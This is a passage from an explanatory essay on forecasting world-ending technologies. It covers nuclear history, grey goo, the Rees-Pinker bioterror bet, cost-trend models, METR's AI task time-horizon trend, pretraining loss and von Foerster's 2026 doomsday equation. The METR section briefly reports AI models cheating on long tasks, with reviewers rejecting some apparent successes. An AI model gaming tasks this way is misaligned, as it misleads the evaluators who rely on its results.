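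Leo Szilard, the physicist who later warned about the cobalt bomb, was then a refugee in London. A newspaper report of the speech annoyed him, and within weeks he had thought of a way around the obstacle. The neutron, which another of Rutherford's colleagues had discovered in 1932, has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could trigger two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would then supply its own energy, without an outside machine.

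Szilard did not know which element would work, and he spent years on the wrong ones. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it no longer needed to maintain the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard hurriedly withdrew his letter. The first reactor ran in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, less than twelve years after the speech in Leicester.

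Some of Rutherford's defenders point out that newspapers gave different versions of his words. In one, he dismissed only the use of atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal", which was true. Historians have also reported that he privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject. But in *The Newer Alchemy* (1937), he still thought the outlook for useful energy unpromising, three years after physicists began bombarding uranium with neutrons. Even on the most charitable reading, his public statements gave no reason to expect a bomb by 1945.

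Szilard's case also shows that a forecast can influence its own outcome. He read Wells's novel in 1932 and later said it helped him see what a chain reaction would mean and why he should keep his patent secret.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device built only to destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States, and would go off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. In theory, no enemy would then dare to attack. Kahn intended the machine as a criticism of this kind of reasoning. He thought almost everyone would reject it because a false alarm or a single miscalculation could kill everybody.

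Kahn nevertheless guessed that a well-supported project, if begun at once, could build the machine by 1970 for $10 billion to $100 billion (roughly $110 billion to $1.1 trillion in today's money). The entire American defence budget was then a little under $50 billion a year. He expected the machine to work through radioactivity or a drastic change in climate, but conceded that even then a few especially well-prepared groups might survive, so the machine he described falls slightly short of an extinction-level capability.

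No government is known to have begun such a project, so the forecast was not tested. The Soviet Union did build something like the trigger, the Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s and could pass on launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership. But Perimeter would have fired ordinary nuclear missiles, and people remained part of the process. Kahn said engineers could build the machine by 1970 if someone paid them to, so readers who quote him as predicting that it would exist by then leave out the condition. His later book *The Year 2000* contains many forecasts that did not depend on such a funding decision.

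### Machines that copy themselves

Nanotechnology shifted the worry from energy to replication. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler noted that the machines would run out of raw materials long before they outweighed the Earth. He was concerned about a version that could feed on living things, which might spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. This outcome became known as "grey goo".

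Drexler concentrated on what physical law allows, which he thought was easier to foresee than when anyone would build it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was more definite about timing. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, he wrote that the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He had just learned that physicists were making progress with electronic components built from single molecules. He was most alarmed that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics might let a small group cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.

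Joy's deadline passed in 2020 without an assembler. That is weak evidence on whether assemblers are possible, since a critic in 1924 could have pointed out that Soddy's weapon had not been built either. Drexler had already revised the threat in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix. They argued that nanotechnology factories would not need free-living machines that copied themselves, so a grey-goo accident was unlikely, though someone might still build such machines deliberately.

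### Rees's odds and his bet

In a 2003 book, the British astronomer Martin Rees gave perhaps the most quoted odds, putting the chance that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". Some summaries report this as a 50% chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim. Rees discussed extinction, including the remote possibility that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, but he did not give it those odds. The book's titles, *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States, have added to the confusion. Rees has said that he wanted a question mark after the British title and the publisher removed it.

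Rees's forecast runs to 2100. If the risk were constant, a 50% chance of civilisation not lasting those 97 years would amount to about 0.7% a year, or 15% by the end of 2026. Civilisation therefore had an 85% chance of lasting this long even if Rees was right, so its survival so far is very weak evidence against his forecast.

In 2002 Rees also made a prediction with a much earlier deadline on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. He predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. He expected thousands or even millions of people to have the necessary skills by then, as the science writer Matt Ridley recounts, and thought regulation would work about as well as the drug laws.

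The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 on the other side in 2017. He argued from the base rate of known cases, which were a religious cult that poisoned 751 people without killing any, anthrax letters that killed five, and a Soviet anthrax leak that killed 66. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise much simpler attacks would happen every day.

Covid-19 was easily large enough to count. According to Ridley, authorities had confirmed about half a million deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The bet now depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or passed to people from animals. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) wrote that neither man had foreseen such an ambiguous cause, so they had not set rigorous rules for deciding it. They soon agreed that a laboratory origin would mean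 Rees had won, and that the early scientific consensus for an animal origin was not convincing enough to settle the bet.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed to settle their bet using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that the virus was more likely than not to have come from a laboratory. Ridley, who believes that it did, checked the list shortly before the deadline and found that most of the agencies had expressed no view and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed. The question resolved as "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed terms.

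Pinker himself doubted that he deserved to win the bet. He told Ridley that he would put the probability that Covid came from a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought that the odds had shifted that way. The bet depended on whether health agencies would make a public statement, which is a matter of politics and caution as well as evidence, and statements by intelligence agencies did not count. Fortune (2025) reported that when the CIA concluded in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely, it had no new evidence and still considered both origins plausible. According to Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the Biden White House's response to Covid, said in August 2026 that a leak was the most likely explanation.

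A win for Rees would have shown little about extinction, because a disease can cause a million casualties, about one person in 8,000, even if it is far from able to kill everyone.

### Hits, misses and forecasts not yet due

The verdicts below apply to the specific claim in each row. The hits all concern nuclear weapons as such, not an extinction-level capability.

| Forecast | Date or horizon | What happened | Verdict |
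|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1862: science could let humanity destroy itself | "Some day", perhaps after many centuries | Nuclear weapons from 1945, but no clear extinction-level capability | Not yet due |
| Soddy, 1904: a weapon that could destroy the Earth | None, and only if someone could control the energy | Atomic bomb in 1945, far weaker than that | Right about the energy, not the scale |
| Wells, 1914: atomic bombs in war | 1956 | 1945 | Hit, but 11 years late |
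| Wells, 1914: small groups could use them | By 1956 | No known case | Miss |
| Churchill, 1924: humanity can already exterminate itself | 1924 | It could not | Miss |
| Churchill, 1931: explosives that could annihilate nations | About fifty years | Large hydrogen bomb arsenals by the early 1960s | Hit |
| Haldane, 1923: atomic energy unlikely to pay | None | Commercial nuclear power in the 1950s | Miss |
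| Rutherford, 1933: atomic power is "moonshine" | None, or present means only | Reactor in 1942, bomb in 1945 | Miss, or true but misleading |
| Kahn, 1960: a doomsday machine is feasible | 1970, if work began at once | No known project | Untested |
| Joy, 2000: breakthrough to assemblers | 2020 | None | Miss |
| Rees, 2002: a million casualties from bioterror or bioerror | 2020 | Covid-19, of disputed origin | Miss under the agreed terms |
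| Rees, 2003: even odds, at best, for civilisation | 2100 | Civilisation survives so far | Not yet due |

Dividing the hits by the total would give a misleading accuracy rate, because whether a forecast is remembered depends partly on how it turned out. People remember Wells because atomic bombs exist. If physicists had found no way to release the energy, *The World Set Free* would be forgotten like many other novels about wonderful weapons, and nobody would list it as a failure. Suppose 100 writers had predicted an ultimate weapon and ten had been right, but later historians recalled nine of those ten and only five of the other 90. Their list would show nine hits out of 14, or 64%, when the true rate was 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Some forecasts are also remembered because they were wrong. Rutherford's remark is famous for this reason, while cautious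 statements that proved correct attract no such attention.

A single book can score very differently depending on which of its predictions are counted. Wells thought his novel had far more misses than hits, but historians mostly quote the hits. A fairer test would choose a source before anyone looked at the outcomes, then score every prediction in it.

The successful forecasts are not independent either. Soddy, Wells and Churchill all get credit for predicting the same discovery, and Wells took his physics from Soddy, so together they are closer to one correct forecast than to three.

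### What the better forecasts had in common

The best of these forecasts began with a measured quantity. Soddy knew how much energy radium gave off, and Churchill could work out what fusion would yield. Adams had only a general impression that engines were becoming more powerful, so he could not say what kind of weapon would come or when.

But Rutherford and Haldane knew about the same energy and reached the opposite conclusion, so knowing how much energy is stored cannot be enough to predict when a weapon will be built. It shows that a weapon might be possible, but a forecast of the date also requires a mechanism for releasing the energy, and nobody had a working one before 1938. Wells came within eleven years largely by luck, as his remark about 2056 shows.

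Once physicists understood fission, they could estimate the remaining work. In the summer of 1941 a British government committee known as MAUD reported that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. That estimate was about a year and a half too early. The error was much smaller than Wells's in years, but about the same as a proportion of the time between forecast and bomb. But the committee could say which isotope it needed, roughly how much, and what sort of plant would produce it, so others could check the estimate and revise it as the work went on.

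Joy's position was more like Soddy's. Bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves, and the arithmetic of doubling is sound, but nobody in 2000 could describe the steps from existing chemistry to a first assembler. Joy's estimate of twenty years was a guess about how long it would take to find those steps.

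## Extending measured trends, and how the error grows

Joy had to guess because nobody had measured progress towards an assembler. When a technology's progress has been measured, forecasters can project its past rate of change forward, a method called trend extrapolation. Simple versions have matched or beaten human forecasters in several tests. Anyone can also test the method on old data to see how large its errors usually are.

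### From a trend to a date

A forecaster chooses something to measure, estimates how fast it is changing, decides what value would mark the arrival of the capability, and works out when the trend will reach that value. If the quantity changes by a steady proportion each year, the waiting time is

T = ln(R) / r

Here R is the ratio between today's value and the threshold, ln is the natural logarithm, and r is the yearly rate of change.

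*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after their price had fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980. Suppose buyers would abandon a rival source of power once panels cost $0.20 per watt (an invented threshold). The price would then have to fall by a factor of 4.1. The natural logarithm of 4.1 is 1.41, and dividing that by 0.10 gives 14 years, so the forecast date is 2027.

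Price records supply everything in this example except the threshold. A forecaster can take the threshold for solar panels from the price of the competing technology, but nobody has a comparable figure for an extinction-level capability.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors became about 39% cheaper each year and American milk only about 2%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has used such curves to predict when much larger events will happen.

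Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production (the total number ever made) instead of time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright studied how the cost of an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. His law is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, so his original law did not cover a change of design, such as the step from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs.

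Under Moore's law, a technology keeps improving even if production stops, but under Wright's law it improves only if people keep making it. If Wright's law holds, a government could get a weapon sooner by building more of its components, or delay it by building none.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies. They made forecasts from past dates, using only earlier data, and compared them with actual costs. Wright's law did best and Moore's was close behind, according to a summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, so each extra year added more error than the one before.

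The two laws nearly tied because production of most of these technologies grew by a roughly steady percentage each year, and in that case the laws predict almost the same costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

### How the error grows

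Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far to trust such a forecast at each horizon. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost y changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n, whose typical size (standard deviation) is K. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. With an ordinary trend line, a bad year is a temporary departure, and the forecast cost returns to the line.

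The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it for τ years. Two things then go wrong. New shocks accumulate, which adds K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and this mistake repeats every year, which adds K²τ²/m. Together they give

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

This simple form applies when the forecaster knows K. If the forecaster also has to estimate K, the squared error is multiplied by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), a 12% increase when m is 20.

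For solar panels K is 0.15, and the table uses that figure with 20 years of data. A factor of 1.8 means the true cost has about a two-in-three chance of lying between the forecast divided by 1.8 and the forecast multiplied by 1.8. The last column allows for shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond found they needed this allowance to match real errors.

| Horizon (years) | From new shocks, τ | From the wrong drift, τ²/m | One standard deviation, simple form | With persistent shocks |
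|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 125 | factor of 7.3 | factor of 15 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | factor of 39 | factor of about 150 |

Most of the squared error in a ten-year forecast comes from new shocks, but in a hundred-year forecast five-sixths of it comes from misjudging the drift. Longer records therefore help most with distant forecasts, provided the old data still describe the same process.

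A forecast can still be informative when its error is a factor of 39. A cost that falls at a log rate of 0.10 a year for a century ends up about 22,000 times lower. A forecaster who trusted the model could therefore be confident of a large fall, but wouldn't know whether it would be several hundredfold or several hundred thousandfold.

Dividing the logarithmic error in cost by the yearly rate of decline gives the approximate error in the forecast date. For solar panels, the simple form gives an error of about 6 years either way at a ten-year horizon and 37 years at a hundred. Transistors have larger shocks (K is 0.24), so a century-long cost forecast based on 20 years of data would be uncertain by a factor of more than 350. But their cost falls five times as fast, so the date is uncertain by only about 12 years. If a steep trend continues, it can give a fairly precise date even when its values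 are very uncertain.

### Checking the formula against the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and household goods. For each one, they took six consecutive years of costs, which gives five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Many of the forecasts overlapped, so Farmer and Lafond also simulated cost histories to see how much the results could vary by chance.

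The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as its simple form predicts. Adding persistent shocks to the formula accounted for the difference. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of persistence that best fitted the errors, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice, though a single value worked across all 20 horizons. When they estimated persistence directly from the cost records, they got a much lower value. Something else, such as an occasional change in the trend itself, may therefore account for part of the extra error.

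The test also excluded technologies that had not clearly improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, after looking at the full record of each. A forecaster in the late 1950s, when nuclear power and solar panels had both recently entered use, could not have known which to drop. Solar panels have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled in cost. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results changed little when they removed or restored data, but the formula is still a better description of technologies that kept improving than of a new one whose future is unknown.

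Nobody has tested the hundred-year row of the table. It extends an error formula five times further than the longest horizon in the main test and assumes a constant rate of progress for the whole century. Farmer and Lafond note that computing has improved at an accelerating rate over long periods, which suggests that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

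### Bigger bombs

The most obvious measure of destructive power is the explosive yield of the largest bomb. The first atomic bomb, in July 1945, had a yield of about 0.02 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The first full-scale hydrogen bomb reached 10 megatons in 1952, an American test in 1954 reached 15, and a Soviet test in October 1961 reached about 50. The largest yield therefore grew more than 2,000-fold in 16 years, doubling about every year and a half.

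Someone in 1961 could have extended this trend to estimate when technology could cause human extinction. One possible threshold is the energy released by the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, about 100 million megatons. Reaching it would take 21 more doublings, which gives a date of about 1993. Using only the tests from 1954 onwards, when progress was slower, gives about 2054. The 61-year gap comes entirely from the choice of data for estimating the rate.

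Both forecasts would have been wrong, because the trend stopped and no country has tested a larger bomb since. Engineers could have built one. The Soviet designers had deliberately halved their bomb's yield, and in 1954 Teller's laboratory had proposed a 10,000-megaton weapon, which the American government never built. But very large bombs are heavy and waste much of their energy on places they have already destroyed. The area a blast flattens grows only as the two-thirds power of the yield, so fifty 1-megaton bombs can flatten almost four times as much ground as one 50-megaton bomb. As missiles became more accurate, both sides preferred smaller warheads and more of them.

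Farmer and Lafond's formula measures how far a technology usually strays from its trend while people are still trying to improve it, so it would not have predicted that bomb yields would stop growing. Buyers almost always want cheaper solar panels, but armed forces had no use for bombs above a certain yield. Forecasting destructive power therefore also requires forecasting demand for it.

### Cheaper DNA

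People who worry about engineered disease are concerned about DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order. In about 2000, companies charged roughly $10 for each base, or letter, of a synthetic gene. By about 2017 the lowest prices had fallen below 10 cents, an average drop of about 24% a year. They have changed much less since, and in the mid-2020s large suppliers still advertised prices of roughly 7 to 9 cents. At the earlier rate, the price would have been close to 1 cent by 2025. The cost of sequencing, or reading, DNA fell faster, by more than half each year in Farmer and Lafond's data, but with larger shocks than any other technology they studied.

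Even a perfect forecast of the synthesis price would not show when an extinction-level pathogen could be made. DNA is only one component, and nobody has shown that its price is the obstacle to making such a pathogen. If the obstacle is knowledge or skill, the price could fall to zero without removing it. The price may also have stopped mattering years ago. A cost trend can show that one obstacle is shrinking, which is relevant to the small-group date, but a separate argument is needed to show which obstacle will be removed last.

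### How long a task AI can finish

For AI, the most widely cited trend comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It ranks more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity by how long they take a human expert. METR hired professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. It then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model, showing how its chance of success fell as the human time rose. The main result for each model is its "time horizon", the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how far ahead a forecast looks, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

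METR lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR first reported about 14.5 hours but later corrected a mistake in its analysis. When it added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

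METR originally estimated that task length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's later data, estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Metavert gives 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

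Suppose the threshold is a task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. Reaching it from 12 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, the trend reaches the threshold in autumn 2028, and the 95% interval for the doubling time gives a range from spring 2028 to spring 2029. At the original doubling time of seven months, the trend would reach it in mid-2030.

Errors in the task lengths matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every task length 2.3 times too high or too low, but this would move the forecast date by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have used stronger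 experts on the harder tasks. Cheating is another problem. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

These measured trends don't give a date for extinction-level AI. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with answers that a computer can check, and AI does worse on messier work. As part of the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nobody knows what task length, if any, would correspond to RAND's four requirements, which include control of physical systems and the ability to operate without human maintenance.

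### A trend that broke upwards

The bomb trend stopped, but trends can also speed up. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code.

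In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break between them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Someone who extended the earlier line would have expected a year's progress at the new rate to take about seven years. The size of the speed-up depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

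The cause is disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once. If so, the slow years were as unusual as the fast months, and the long-run rate lies between them, at very roughly 0.04 a year. A further fall of 0.5 would take about 23 years at the slow rate, 12 at the long-run rate and 3 at the fast rate.

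Data from a second company, Anthropic, give the catch-up explanation some support. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. The post's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

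General measures of AI capability show no matching break in early 2026. The loss also failed to reflect much of the earlier progress, and changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

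The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster can extend the loss curve to any year, but without such a prediction cannot tell which point on it would be dangerous.

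## Laws of accelerating progress used to fix dates

Extrapolating the falling cost of solar panels assumes only that one technology will keep improving. Some writers have claimed much more. They argue that history as a whole follows a mathematical law, and that the law can be used to date history's climax. This claim requires three assumptions. First, a single quantity, such as population or energy use, must capture progress. Second, the curve fitted to that quantity's past must be the correct one, since many curves can fit the same data and then diverge. Third, nothing can disrupt the trend before the predicted date.

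### Adams's square roots

Henry Adams, who in an 1862 letter had imagined humanity blowing up the world, finished his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909. It appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physics, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and applied it to human thought. In his scheme, a Religious Phase lasted until about 1600 and a Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo, Newton and the steam engine, lasted until about 1900. An Electric Phase and then an "Ethereal" one would follow.

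He got dates by assuming a "law of squares", in which thought moves in each phase at the square of its average speed in the phase before. He then took the length of each phase in years to be the square root of the length of the previous one. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, so the Electric Phase would last about 17 and the Ethereal Phase about 4, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

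Adams suggested that the Mechanical Phase might have ended around 1870, when the dynamo came into use, or might run for another century.

| | Ends 1870 | Ends 1900 | Ends 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Phase (years) | 270 | 300 | 400 |
| Electric Phase (years) | 16.4 | 17.3 | 20 |
| Ethereal Phase (years) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Thought reaches its limit | 1890 | 1921 | 2024 |

The last column is Adams's own variant, which he rounded to "about 2025". He called the effect of the extra century negligible. It lengthens the final phase by only about four months, but it moves the final date by 103 years. He did not work out the 1870 version, which would have put the limit of thought 18 years before he wrote.

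The rule has a deeper fault, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The limit arrives in 1905 if the calculation is done in months, and around 2205 if it is done in centuries. The series also has no end. Repeated square roots shrink towards 1 without reaching it, so with years as the unit, further phases would continue indefinitely, each eventually lasting a little over a year. Adams got an end date by stopping at the fourth phase.

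His evidence for acceleration was also thin. He thought society's power, "measured by any standard known to science", had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, but world coal output, the one series he mentions, grew well under a hundredfold. He admitted much of this uncertainty and left physicists to find the right formula and values. He did not forecast extinction for 1921, but suggested that thought might settle into a long stationary period, or that humanity might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences he could not foresee.

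### Population and the year 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, used world population in *Doomsday* (1960), a quantity that people had tried to count. They gathered 24 estimates of it for dates from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any they suspected were copied from another.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and can therefore cooperate against nature, so a larger population may raise living standards and grow faster still. In *News just in*, Hart (2026) contrasts people with bacteria in a warm dish, which keep doubling every few hours but cannot invent anything.

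If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, then

dN/dt = cN²

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, c, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Exponential growth never does this, because its rate stays fixed. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line while this faster kind curves upwards, as Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, explains.

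Von Foerster and colleagues let the data choose the exponent and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The decimal date is 13 November 2026, a Friday. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains, so the intervals keep shrinking. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

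The paper's most quoted line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". By the formula, this would happen suddenly, as each person would still have a square metre of land until about 11 hours before the end.

### When the population law failed

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
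|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | about 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | about 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | about 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | about 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | about 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% | about 1% |

For three decades the totals looked good. Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Even in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was ahead of the formula, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

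The growth rate had already fallen below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, after peaking at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) dates the change of pattern to about 1966, only six years after the forecast. Because the population had risen above the formula's prediction during the years of fast growth, the totals stayed close to the forecast for about two more decades, and anyone checking only them would have noticed the failure very late.

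Von Foerster and colleagues reported an error of 5.5 years either way for their date. This error measures how far past population estimates scatter around the curve, and doesn't account for the chance that the curve is wrong. Even if the date were moved to 2032, the late end of the range, the curve would give about 33 billion people in November 2026, four times the real number.

They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured these hypothetical errors against their own predicted date, which had not yet been tested. The shrinking error shows that successive fits would have agreed with one another, but it does not show whether the growth would continue.

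The formula also fails when extended backwards. It puts a population of one about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. Von Foerster and colleagues treated this as a joke and accepted that their assumption about communication must fail at some point in the distant past. *Global population* (2024), which tracks population growth from about 12,000 years ago, finds several changes in the growth pattern, including one around the fall of the Roman Empire. A single smooth curve through two thousand years had averaged over some of these changes.

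Forecasts that allow for an end to accelerating growth can also be wrong. *Footprints to singularity* (2021) modelled accelerating growth that exhausts its surroundings and collapses. It forecast with 80% confidence a world population of 7.0 to 7.5 billion in 2020, with a peak between 2018 and 2023 at no more than 7.6 billion. The actual population was about 7.9 billion in 2020 and passed 8 billion in 2022.

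### What people wrote when the date arrived

The forecast drew some commentary in November 2026, much of it about whether it was meant seriously. The population biologist Joel Cohen said in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern also doubted that von Foerster and his two co-authors had expected humanity to end that day, and thought people still remembered the mathematics because of the theatrical date.

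Rocha (2026), who had discussed von Foerster's paper with him, goes further in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, describing the paper as a tongue-in-cheek argument against trusting past data about a system that can adapt. The paper only partly supports this, and reads more like a warning with jokes in it than a demonstration that extrapolation cannot work. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold the population steady. But it also says that such a control would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

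Cohen said the forecast failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That criticism is fair to the equation, which has no term for choice, but less fair to the paper, which proposed cutting the average family to just over two children. The world average has since fallen from about five children per woman to a little over two, mostly without the taxes on large families that the paper mentioned.

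Four days after the date, Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, criticized forecasts of doom in general, arguing that charts and simulations make them seem more objective than they are. Recht was writing about the 1970s population models and current warnings about AI, not the 1960 paper, but that paper's "2026.87 ± 5.50" is a good example of the problem. Recht also argues that exponential progress in engineering requires exponentially growing resources. If so, a curve of technical progress partly reflects how much people have been willing to spend, and it can flatten when they stop spending.

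### Kurzweil's law and the S-curve objection

Ray Kurzweil set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay and developed it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress accelerates. By his figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by the century's end. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade.

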